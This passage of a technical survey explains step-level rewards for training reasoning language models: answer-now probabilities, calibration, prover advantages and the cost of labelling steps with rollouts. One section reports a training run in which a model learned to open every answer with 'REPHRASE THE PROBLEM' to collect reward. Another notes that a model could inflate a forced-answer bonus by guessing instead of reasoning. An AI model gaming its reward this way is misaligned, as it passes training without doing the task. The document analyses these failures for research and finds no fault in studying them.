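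The difference between the two values depends on the size of the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probes succeeded earliest in the largest model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, their accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need several reasoning steps to answer a question that a large model can answer from memory.

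Forced answers also did worse relative to the probes in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that the answer prompt may be unlike anything the model would write at that point. So some of the answer-now bias may come from the interruption itself rather than from the unfinished reasoning. The interruption is unnatural even without an answer prompt. When Zhou and colleagues closed the reasoning of their 1.5-billion-parameter model without one, in 69% of cases the model gave no boxed answer within 220 tokens and usually went back to reasoning.

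Forecasting is a different kind of task because the model often lacks the facts that would settle the question. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model on questions about real events, sampling ten answers per question with normal reasoning and ten forced answers with the reasoning left empty. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two question sets from a different news source. One forward pass reproduced the distribution of sampled forced answers almost exactly (correlation 0.982).

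Reasoning improved accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 points, even though it changed the most common answer on a third of the questions. Many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or gains on some questions must have offset losses on others. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. The chance of success from answering now can therefore be close to the chance after reasoning on average, but very different on individual questions.

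On this evidence, answering now and reasoning on give nearly the same value for tool selection and for questions that a large model can answer from memory. For forecasting, the two values are close only on average. They differ most early in multi-step maths and science problems. This limits the answer-now probability as a low-compute substitute for the value of reasoning on, because where it is most accurate, the reasoning changes little and there is little progress to reward.

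A high value at the start doesn't by itself mean that the answer is settled. Du and colleagues found that thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses whose value stayed above 0.5 throughout, from 24% to 61%. But these values come from rollouts that include all the remaining reasoning. For example, a model may solve a long multiplication nearly every time and still be unable to give the product immediately.

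### Does confidence have to rise?

Yoon and colleagues prove for PACR that confidence in the correct answer does not fall on average, but their proof covers only steps from a model that has already seen the answer. The same algebra shows that confidence does not rise on average when $\pi$ samples the steps normally.

Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, and suppose that the model's probabilities for steps and answers all come from one consistent joint distribution. Bayes' rule then relates the effect of a step on the answer to the effect of the answer on the step:

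$$\frac{p(y^* \mid s, a)}{p(y^* \mid s)} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s, y^*)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the confidence gain $C$. If the model knows $y^*$ when it chooses the step, the average gain is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s, y^*) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, y^*)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, y^*) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \ge 0.$$

This is Proposition 1 of PACR. If $\pi$ chooses the step without knowing the answer, only the weights in the average change:

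$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, y^*)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, y^*)\big) \le 0.$$

The average is now never positive, and it is zero only if knowing the answer would make no difference to the choice of step.

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.50. The next step is equally likely under $\pi$ to be correct, which raises the probability to 0.90, or mistaken, which lowers it to 0.10.

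| Next step | Confidence gain | Chance under $\pi$ | Chance if the model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.59 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistaken | −1.61 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average gain | | −0.51 | +0.37 |

The average probability after a step from $\pi$ is still 0.50, but the average log probability falls because the drop to 0.10 is much larger on a log scale than the rise to 0.90.

Under the consistency assumption, a model that knows the answer chooses its steps exactly as often as they occur in traces of $\pi$ that end with that answer. Proposition 1 therefore describes successful traces, in which confidence naturally rises. It gives no reason to expect confidence to rise in all the traces that a model samples during training.

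But Zhou and colleagues measured such a rise. Forced-answer accuracy rose by 21.5 points between 512 and 1,024 tokens, when nearly all the sampled traces were still running, whether or not they went on to succeed. A consistent probability could not rise like that on average, so the early readings must have been too low as forecasts of whether the final answer would be correct, because they left out work that the model was about to do.

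The reason is that the proof assumes the two targets are the same. In the model's normal reasoning, the probability that a trace ends with $y^*$ is $V^{\pi}(s)$, again assuming one correct wording, and Bayes' rule holds for it. For $p(y^* \mid s)$, however, Yoon and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to $y^*$ after an answer prompt. They treat it as the model's true posterior, meaning its probability for the answer given everything written so far. If Bayes' rule held for this probability at every step, it would have no drift. Since it also has to match the outcome at the end, it would then equal $V^{\pi}$ at every prefix.

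A rising answer-now probability can still be a useful measure of work completed. But when the drift is positive, an ordinary step raises the probability too, so a positive gain doesn't show that a step was better than the one $\pi$ would usually write. A trainer would have to subtract the drift to compare a step with the average one, as the advantage does.

A trainer can't detect the drift from the share of steps with a positive gain, which Yoon and colleagues report, because a perfectly consistent probability could rise slightly at nine steps in ten and fall sharply at the tenth. The trainer has to average the changes in probability over all sampled traces, including the failures, and follow the same traces from one point to the next.

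### When a probability can stand in for value

A probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so events given a probability of 0.70 should happen 70% of the time. For an unfinished solution, the answer-now probability is calibrated for immediate answers almost by construction, because it is the chance that the model writes the correct answer when sampled at temperature 1. To estimate value, it would have to match how often the model succeeds after further reasoning.

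Even that kind of calibration would not be enough to reward steps, because it only constrains the average value of prefixes with the same answer-now probability, and a step's reward depends on the difference in value between the prefixes before and after it. In the counting problem, the answer-now probability is 0.10 at three prefixes whose values are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.92. A trainer could calibrate it across the three by replacing 0.10 with their average value, 0.71, but the number would still be the same before and after the plan, so the plan would still get no reward.

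Zhou and colleagues define a stricter condition, dynamic calibration, which requires the drift to be zero at every prefix. A constant estimate of 0.30 would also satisfy this, so a second condition is needed: the estimate must equal the outcome at the end of the trace. Together, the two conditions make the estimate equal to $V^{\pi}$ at every prefix. But an answer-now probability cannot have zero drift on a task where reasoning is expected to improve the answer. The trainer has no reason to want zero drift in that probability, since the purpose of the reasoning is to improve the answer.

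A probe can be trained to directly predict success after further reasoning, but good calibration scores don't guarantee accurate step rewards there either. Zhou and colleagues give an example of how a calibrated prediction can drift. A fair coin determines the outcome, and an early signal predicts it correctly 80% of the time. Given a favourable signal, the probe predicts 0.80. If it then loses access to the signal, its best prediction is 0.50, and at the end it receives the outcome. Each prediction is calibrated given the information available to the probe. The true value stays at 0.80 when the signal disappears, but a step reward based on the probe would be −0.30.

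The same problem can appear in practice. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies within groups of similar predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict forced-answer correctness, and one had an expected calibration error of only 0.02. They also trained a second model to predict how that probe's reading would change. It predicted an average rise of 0.0137 per step, but the actual average rise was 0.0002.

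The direct check is to choose prefixes without regard to how their traces ended, sample rollouts from each, and compare the success rates with the answer-now probabilities. The comparison should separate prefixes that end after a plan from those that end after a calculation, and early prefixes from late ones. If the bias is about the same in every group, it will mostly cancel out of the step rewards. If it is much larger after plans than after calculations, as in the counting problem, the rewards will favour calculations.

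## Measuring progress with a different model or policy

Even a trainer who could measure $V^{\pi}$ exactly might not want to reward changes in it. Setlur and colleagues argue that progress should come from the success rate of a different policy, the prover $\mu$. Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds the prover's advantage as a bonus, so that a step $a$ from a prefix $s$ earns

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

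They call this the effective reward. The outcome reward supplies the first term on average, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. To avoid sampling rollouts for every step during training, they train a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's advantage from the text.

### Why the base policy's own progress adds nothing

The simplest prover is the base policy itself. With $\mu = \pi$, the effective reward becomes

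$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\right] = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s).$$

Training makes each step more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The last term is the same for every step that $\pi$ can generate from $s$. Since the probabilities of those steps add up to 1, adding the same amount to all of their rewards has no effect on the expected update. The remaining term, $(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives an update in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. With $\alpha = 1$ the update is twice as large, which doubling the learning rate would also achieve.

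This argument is about the expected update, not noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues replace a less accurate estimate of $A^{\pi}$ with rollout estimates, which can still help by making the update more accurate.

The argument also doesn't apply to beam search, which compares steps from different prefixes. In the earlier example, the search keeps a step with a Q of 0.55 and an advantage of −0.05, and discards a more promising one with a Q of 0.50 and an advantage of +0.20. The effective reward ranks the discarded step higher once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. When Setlur and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for search, they used the base policy as its own prover, and values between 0.2 and 0.6 beat Q alone for all three of their models.

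### Provers that are too weak or too strong

Advantages computed under a different prover policy can carry new information, but only if the prover's success rate depends on which step $\pi$ wrote. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so in both cases a step barely changes the success rate.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$. The base policy sometimes decides to eliminate $y$, which is a good start, and sometimes writes that the equations imply $10x + 9y = 25$, which is false. A very capable prover discards the false equation and still finds $x = 1$, $y = 7$, so both steps get an advantage of zero. A less capable prover finds the correct answer after the good step but gets a wrong answer when it builds on the false equation, so its success rate distinguishes the two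 steps.

For this reason a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train. Suppose a strong base policy succeeds 98% of the time after a correct step and 88% of the time after a mistake, because it usually catches the mistake. A weaker model that succeeds 60% of the time after the correct step and 5% after the mistake shows the difference between the steps much more clearly.

### Two conditions on a prover

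A large difference in advantage between steps does not help if the prover ranks the wrong steps higher. Setlur and colleagues therefore require that a prover's advantages vary across the steps $\pi$ generates and that its ranking of those steps not conflict too much with $\pi$'s own. They call such provers complementary.

Their Theorem 3.1 puts both conditions into a lower bound on how much one update improves the base policy. In the published version of the paper, Setlur and colleagues state it as

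$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right] \;\ge\; c\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate and $c$ is a positive constant. The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes steps. The average product measures alignment, and it is positive when the two policies tend to favour the same steps. The theorem assumes an idealised update with exact values for every possible step and a separate adjustable probability for each step at each prefix.

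The variance term is doubtful. For a very small learning rate, the improvement can be calculated directly. The update multiplies the probability of each step by roughly one plus $\eta$ times its effective reward, measured relative to the average. At a given prefix, the resulting gain in the base policy's success rate is approximately

$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,A^{\mu}(s,a)\right]\Big),$$

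and the total improvement adds up these gains over the prefixes that the new policy visits. The first term comes from the outcome reward. The prover contributes only the second, and the variance of $A^{\mu}$ doesn't appear by itself. The proof in the preprint obtains that variance by reversing the sign of an inner product between two lines. With the sign corrected, the proof no longer guarantees an improvement.

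The two conditions survive this correction in a slightly different form. Because $A^{\pi}$ averages zero under $\pi$, the prover's contribution is a covariance, which is a product of three factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\right] = \text{correlation} \times \text{spread of } A^{\pi} \times \text{spread of } A^{\mu},$$

where "spread" means the standard deviation over the steps that $\pi$ might write. A prover that distinguishes steps strongly contributes more, provided that its ranking agrees with $\pi$'s. But the product also contains the spread of $\pi$'s own advantages. If $\pi$ almost never succeeds whichever step it writes, that factor is close to zero, and no prover can improve its success rate much in the next update.

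The divisibility problem shows the effect of a prover that is too strong. After step 2, the correct next step has an advantage of +0.40 under $\pi$ and either mistake has an advantage of −0.40, so the outcome reward contributes 0.16. Suppose the strong model succeeds 99% of the time after the correct step and 95% of the time after a mistake. Its advantages are +0.02 and −0.02, so it contributes only 0.008 with $\alpha = 1$.

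### Best-of-K provers

A convenient way to get a stronger prover without a second model is to let $\pi$ try several times. The best-of-$K$ policy samples $K$ completions from a prefix and returns one that is correct, if there is one. Its success rate has the same formula as the chance of a hard label of 1:

$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^{K}.$$

The formula assumes that the policy can recognise a correct answer, which is easy in training because the answer is known. The table shows how much two steps would gain under various such provers.

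| Completions per attempt | Step that raises $\pi$'s success from 0.02 to 0.04 | Step that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ($\pi$ itself) | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| 4 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| 32 | +0.25 | +0.00001 |

In the hard position, the measured gain from the step is more than twelve times as large under best-of-32 as under $\pi$. In the easier position, best-of-32 succeeds almost every time both before and after the step, so the gain disappears. The gain is largest with 34 completions in the hard position and with only two in the easier one. The best prover therefore depends on how hard the position is. A single trace can contain both hard and easier positions, since success becomes more likely once the model has found the right approach.

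The slope of the formula, $K(1-Q^{\pi})^{K-1}$, is the factor by which a best-of-$K$ prover scales small changes in $\pi$'s success rate. Best-of-4 magnifies these changes when the success rate is below about 0.37 and shrinks them above that. For best-of-32, the crossover is at about 0.11. Training with these provers therefore puts more weight on positions where the base policy usually fails and less on those where it already does well.

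Best-of-$K$ provers meet the alignment condition automatically, because $Q^{\mu}$ rises whenever $Q^{\pi}$ does, so both policies rank the steps from a given prefix in the same order. A best-of-$K$ prover therefore changes only how much weight to give the difference between steps and adds no information about which step is better. Setlur and colleagues compute the prover's values by applying the formula to a trained prediction of $Q^{\pi}$, which may contain errors. If the prover magnifies a small gain in $Q^{\pi}$ from 0.02 to 0.04, it also magnifies a small prediction error in that range.

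If $\pi$ never succeeds from a prefix, neither does best-of-$K$, for any $K$.

### A test with a hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested provers on an artificial task in which they could control the prover's strength and knew its advantages almost exactly. A small neural network wrote ten tokens and earned a reward of 1 only if they contained the whole of a hidden five-token sequence. The prover was a simple procedure that had access to the sequence. Whenever the latest tokens matched the beginning of the sequence, it favoured the correct next token by an amount that depended on a strength parameter.

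The network started by imitating a policy of strength 5. With the effective reward and a prover of strength 10, it learned to write the sequence every time in fewer than 1,000 training iterations. With the outcome reward alone, it needed more than 10,000. The prover helped only if its strength was between about 8 and 15. Outside that range, its advantages were close to zero at most prefixes, because weaker provers rarely completed the sequence even from a good start and stronger ones completed it from almost anywhere.

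After 100 iterations, neither network was fully trained, but the one trained with the effective reward already produced parts of the sequence. Its chance of producing the whole sequence at least once in $N$ attempts grew five times faster with $N$ than the other network's. The outcome reward gives no credit for a partial match, so it did little to train the other network to produce one.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the prover had an unusual advantage because the researchers built the solution into it. Someone training a model on real problems has to find a useful prover without knowing the solution. All the provers that helped here were also stronger than the initial network, so the test doesn't support the claim that weak provers can help strong policies. That claim depends on the experiments with language models.

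### Search with Gemma models

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned three Gemma 2 models on the MATH competition problems. The models had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The baseline sampled $N$ complete solutions and chose the one with the highest score from an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a finished solution is correct. The alternative, a beam search, tried three next steps from each partial solution and kept the $N$ candidates with the highest effective reward. It then used the same kind of outcome prediction to choose among the finished solutions.

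With best-of-4 provers, beam search was 8–10% more accurate than the baseline. It also needed less computation for the same accuracy. The abstract reports a factor of 1.5 to 5, with the smallest saving for the largest model, but the results section reports 5 to 10.

A comparison with beam search on $Q^{\pi}$ alone shows the prover's effect more clearly, because both methods search step by step. For the 9-billion-parameter model, adding the prover's advantage made the search about eight times as efficient.

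The researchers also compared best-of-2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 provers for the 2-billion-parameter model, and best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size. This fits the formula, since a single $K$ has to work for both hard and easy positions.

Another comparison paired each of the three models as the base policy with each of the three as the prover. In the published version, these provers are the best-of-4 versions of the models. The 2-billion-parameter model did best with the 9-billion-parameter prover, and the 9-billion-parameter model with the 27-billion-parameter prover. But the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than with the 27-billion-parameter one. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the weaker model distinguishes the stronger model's steps better. However, the 27-billion-parameter prover was a best-of-4 version of the base policy itself,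 so the 9-billion-parameter prover may instead have helped because a separately trained model makes different mistakes and so provides new information.

Errors in the trained predictors may also account for some of the gain. At every step of a solution, the effective reward predicted the final outcome better than the trained estimate of $Q^{\pi}$ did. Nothing computed from the same text could predict the outcome better than an exact estimate, because $Q^{\pi}$ is by definition the probability of success. So the added term must have compensated for errors in the estimate, and it may have done the same in the search.

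### Reinforcement learning with Gemma models

The same researchers used the effective reward to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Both models first learned from their own correct solutions, a stage called rejection fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both results were more than 7% better than training with outcome rewards alone. The smaller model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations.

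That sixfold saving doesn't include the rollouts used to build the verifier. For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues estimated the value of more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each, or about 6 million completions. The reinforcement learning run for the 2-billion-parameter model used 10,000 iterations of 32 responses, or 320,000 responses in all.

Setlur and colleagues tried two provers, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models before rejection fine-tuning. The smaller one worked better for both base policies. This is the clearest evidence that a prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train, especially since both base policies overtook both provers within a few updates. The verifiers remained useful even though they stayed fixed throughout. The researchers expect that updating the prover during training would help more, but they did not test this and leave open how to choose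 a good prover for a policy that keeps changing.

The bonus also made the models' solutions more varied. Outcome rewards lower the probability of every step in a failed solution, including the good ones, whereas the prover's bonus can still reward a good step when $\pi$ goes on to fail. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The same model trained with the bonus solved over 7% more problems than the outcome-trained version at every number of attempts up to 128. Combined with beam search, the bonus-trained model also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

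These models wrote at most 512 tokens per response. Current reasoning models write far longer traces and often correct themselves, so a reasoning model used as the prover would recover from more mistakes and might distinguish fewer steps.

### Any policy's advantage preserves the best solution

The experiments suggest that the choice of prover matters a great deal, but a theorem from the following year seems to imply the opposite. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage of any policy is a valid reward for steps, in the sense that the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest success rate.

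The proof uses the same cancellation as potential-based shaping, with $V^{\mu}$ as the potential. For a finished trace with outcome $R$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0).$$

The starting value is the same for every solution to a question, so a policy that maximises the total on the left also maximises the expected outcome. This holds whether $\mu$ is strong, weak or misguided.

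Q-values lack this property. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-stage decision, which can be described as choosing a method and then choosing whether to work carefully or carelessly. Method A gives a reward of 1 for careful work and 0 for careless work, while method B gives 2/3 and 1/2, respectively. The prover always chooses method A and works carelessly.

| Choices | True reward | Sum of the prover's Q-values | Sum of its advantages |
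|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| B, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses method B and loses a third of the achievable reward. The first step's Q-value already includes the 1/2 that the prover would earn from there, and the second step's Q-value counts the same success again. The advantages count each gain only once, so their sums match the true rewards, even though this prover never succeeds with the better method.

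The theorem also covers estimated advantages, but the guarantee weakens as the number of steps, the estimation error and a coverage coefficient grow. This coefficient is large if the data used to estimate the advantages rarely include prefixes that the trained policy visits. It can be enormous for text, because each prefix contains its entire history, so two traces rarely share one.

The theorem is about which policy is best, while Setlur and colleagues' argument is about how quickly training finds it. A prover that succeeds from every prefix has zero advantages until the trace ends, so it satisfies the theorem but gives the learner no help before then.

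Another difference is that the theorem concerns the sum of advantages over a whole trace, while Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own advantage. If a trainer credits each step with its own prover advantage and all later ones, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R - V^{\mu}(s)$. Because $V^{\mu}(s)$ doesn't depend on the step taken from $s$, the expected update is the same as with the outcome reward, whichever prover the trainer uses. Crediting each step only with its own advantage allows the prover to change the update, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

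In the two-stage example, suppose the learner already works carefully in the second stage and only has to choose the method. The effective reward is 1 for method A and $2/3 + \alpha/2$ for method B, so the learner prefers the worse method whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 2/3. Setlur and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. Their good results suggest that their provers seldom misranked steps this badly, but Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out such misranking. The alignment condition is therefore necessary in practice, even though the theorem holds for any prover.

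### How a strong prover taught a model to rephrase

Setlur and colleagues also describe a training failure that strong provers seem to have caused. The model learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training never recovered.

The main text attributes the failure to strong provers, but the appendix shows that the reward in these runs was $Q^{\pi} + \alpha Q^{\mu}$, which uses the prover's Q-value instead of its advantage. If a strong prover solves a problem 97% of the time, it still solves it about 97% of the time after the model restates the question. Restating the question therefore earns about 0.97 from the prover's Q-value and about zero from its advantage.

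The two rewards differ only by $V^{\mu}(s)$, which has no effect on an update that considers every possible step, but real training considers only the steps that the model samples. With Q-values, almost any sampled step earns a positive reward and becomes more likely, while better steps that the model didn't sample become less likely. Subtracting $V^{\mu}(s)$ prevents this. The failure is therefore evidence against using Q-values as rewards. The advantages of a strong prover would have been uninformative but probably harmless.

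### When the base policy never succeeds

A prover seems most valuable for problems that the base policy can't solve at all, because the outcome reward is always zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this case with a path-finding task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches leave the centre and each path has ten nodes. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never found the right path during training with outcome rewards.

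The first prover was a best-of-4 version of the initial model, as Setlur and colleagues recommend. It never succeeded either, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, which assigns step-level credit using the model's own rollouts, failed for the same reason. Every method in the study worked on an easier version with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start.

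Prakash and Buvanesh then built two better provers. They trained one copy of the model on graphs with five branches of five nodes, and it solved the hard graphs about 65% of the time. A second copy, trained on a mix of these graphs and the hard ones, solved about 85%. When best-of-4 versions of these copies served as provers, about 50% and 60% of steps had non-zero advantages. But the base policy's success rate stayed at zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

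The researchers believe that these provers were poorly aligned with the base policy. This is plausible, but they did not measure the alignment. A high share of non-zero advantages doesn't show that the provers distinguished good steps from bad ones, because noise alone can produce it. The study used three rollouts per prefix for step-level credit from the model's own rollouts. With three rollouts, two prefixes with the same true value of 0.50 get different estimates 69% of the time. The best-of-4 versions may also have been too strong. If every graph were equally hard, a model with a 65% success rate would succeed 98.5% of the time with four attempts.

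The formula for the improvement from one update suggests another reason. It depends on the product of the base policy's advantages and the prover's, which was practically zero because the base policy's own advantages were. In that case, a prover can make promising steps more likely, but the success rate doesn't rise until the base policy can also reach a correct answer from those steps.

Changing the training data worked where the rewards had not. When half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes, a model trained with ordinary outcome rewards eventually learned to solve the hard graphs. Much easier problems didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on them. With two branches, for instance, it learned to explore just two before answering. A mixture of all difficulty levels also worked, so the trainer didn't have to know in advance which one would help.

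The study covers a single artificial task and one small model, and the researchers wrote their own version of the prover method because no official code was available. It doesn't contradict the Gemma results, since those models could already solve some of their training problems. Even the problems that the original Gemma model failed 256 times may not have been impossible for it, because a model with a 0.3% success rate would fail 256 times in a row almost half the time. The study does weaken the claim that a prover can replace the base policy's own successes. The evidence supports using a prover to speed up learning where the base policy sometimes succeeds.

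### Answering now as a prover

The answer-now probability is also the success rate of a prover, and Qu and colleagues use forced answers as the prover in their method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning. They divide the reasoning into "episodes", which end when the model changes direction with a word such as "Wait", and measure progress over each episode. They then add the prover's advantage to the outcome reward, as Setlur and colleagues do.

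However, they choose this prover because they want a model that uses its tokens well at any budget, so that it is as close to the answer as possible whenever it is interrupted. Success under forced termination is therefore part of their goal. If the trainer cares only about the final answer, this prover is just one option, and its difference from $V^{\pi}$ may help or harm. Applying the two conditions to it gives some idea of when each is likely, but what follows is inferred from those conditions and invented figures, not from experiments.

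The first condition is that the prover must distinguish steps. The experiment by Bogdan and colleagues suggests that forced answers do this better for calculations than for plans. In the problem of counting numbers that contain a 7, the plan to subtract raises $\pi$'s success rate from 0.40 to 0.80 but leaves the answer-now probability at 0.10. At the planning stage, this prover therefore behaves like one that is too weak, because it fails after both good and bad plans.

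An uninformative prover does little damage because the outcome reward still rewards the plan. Violating the second condition is more serious, because a prover that scores the wrong steps higher works against the outcome reward. Suppose that $\pi$ writes the plan 40% of the time. Otherwise it guesses a number, after which an immediate answer would be correct 25% of the time. But $\pi$ then tries to check the guess with a messy direct count and usually abandons it, so only 13% of these traces end correctly.

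| First step | Chance under $\pi$ | Advantage if $\pi$ continues | Advantage if it must answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to subtract | 0.4 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Guess a number | 0.6 | −0.27 | +0.15 |

The outcome reward contributes 0.107 to the improvement, and the prover contributes $-0.024\,\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ only slows learning of the plan, but if $\alpha$ is above about 4.4, the update makes guessing more likely and lowers the success rate of continued reasoning.

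The two rankings probably agree at calculation steps, since a correct result makes success more likely, and an incorrect one less likely, whether the model stops or continues. They should also agree when a model finds the right answer and later abandons it. In such cases, forced answers can add a useful signal at the step where the answer appears or disappears. The prover is therefore most likely to help the model carry out a solution and most likely to harm its choice of approach. Measuring progress over longer episodes may reduce the harm, because an episode that contains both the plan and the calculation is credited for them together.

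If this prover shares the current model's weights, it also changes during training, so it doesn't fall behind the base policy as a fixed prover does. But the model can then raise the prover's success rate by getting better at guessing from an unfinished trace, without reasoning any better.

The limit that Prakash and Buvanesh found still applies when we read the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling answers. This probability can reveal changes too small to show up in sampled answers, so the bonus need not be exactly zero. But if $\pi$ never completes a correct solution, its own advantages are still close to zero, and making the steps that earn the bonus more likely does not by itself produce a correct solution.

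## Compute cost and the quality of step labels

Suppose a trainer wants to score every step of a 4,000-token trace with 20 steps of 200 tokens each. At each of the 19 boundaries between steps, the trainer can sample eight full rollouts, sample eight short forced answers, or read the probability of the correct answer once.

| Method | Work at each boundary | Tokens generated for the trace |
|---|---|---|
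| Eight rollouts | Write the rest of the solution eight times | 304,000 |
| Eight forced answers | Write at most 16 tokens eight times | At most 2,432 |
| One probability reading | Process a 15-token prompt and answer | None (285 processed) |

In a 4,000-token trace of 20 equal steps, a rollout from the end of step 1 generates 19 more steps, one from the end of step 2 generates 18, and so on. One rollout per boundary therefore takes 190 steps, or 38,000 tokens, and eight per boundary take 304,000 tokens, 76 times the length of the trace. In general, $K$ rollouts at every inner boundary of a trace with $L$ tokens and $M$ equal steps generate $KL(M-1)/2$ tokens.

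This count assumes that each completion is as long as the rest of the original trace and that the trainer reuses the cached prefix. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and one cache covers all 19 prefixes because each is the beginning of the same trace. Without the cache, the model would have to process another 38,000 tokens of prefix. That would add an eighth to the compute needed for the rollouts, but the probability readings would need more than a hundred times as much compute.

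To compute the advantage of step 1, the trainer also needs the value of the question before any reasoning, which the count leaves out. Estimating it with eight rollouts adds 32,000 tokens, although methods such as GRPO already sample several responses to each question.

Generating a token also takes more time than scoring one, even though the arithmetic per token is about the same. A model must generate each token before it can start on the next, and each pass reads all the model's weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter occupies 14 gigabytes, which takes 7 milliseconds to read at 2 terabytes per second. Generating 15 tokens requires 15 such reads, but scoring 15 known tokens requires only one because the model can process them all in the same pass.

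Servers narrow this gap by generating many completions at once, so one read of the weights serves all of them. Rollouts suit this well because they are independent. Token counts alone therefore don't determine how much time a trainer saves.

### Cheaper rollouts

The simplest way to reduce compute is to score fewer boundaries. If the trainer groups the 20 steps into four segments, only three inner boundaries remain, and the rollouts generate 48,000 tokens instead of 304,000. The trainer then learns which segment helped but not which step within it. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) keeps the steps short but scores only four randomly chosen steps per problem.

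A trainer who only wants to find the first error in a wrong solution can use binary search. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method, starting with rollouts sampled from the middle of the solution. If at least one rollout succeeds, the search treats the first half as correct and continues in the second half. If none succeeds, it continues in the first half. A solution of 20 steps needs four or five such tests.

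The saving depends on where the error is, because early boundaries have the longest continuations. These are the costs for the 20-step trace with eight rollouts per test:

| First error | Testing each step in order | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 3 tests, 86,400 tokens | 4 tests, 96,000 tokens |
| Step 17 | 17 tests, 299,200 tokens | 4 tests, 35,200 tokens |

Binary search takes far less compute than testing steps in order when the first error comes late, but slightly more when it comes early, because testing in order can stop at the first error.

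Luo and colleagues assume that judging a prefix by its rollouts never gives the wrong result, but a single wrong result permanently sends the search into the wrong half. With eight rollouts, this would happen 57% of the time for the trace that counts multiples of 24 in the divisibility problem.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the first mistake that adapts to the problem's difficulty. The models tended to make their first mistake early on hard problems and late on easy ones, so the search starts before the middle of the solution on hard problems and after it on easy ones. The method also samples more completions for harder problems, starting with 16 and adding more until enough are correct. It uses 64% less compute than testing steps in order with a fixed number of rollouts.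 A step is labeled correct if the success rate after it is more than half the success rate from the bare question, so a single lucky completion is usually not enough.

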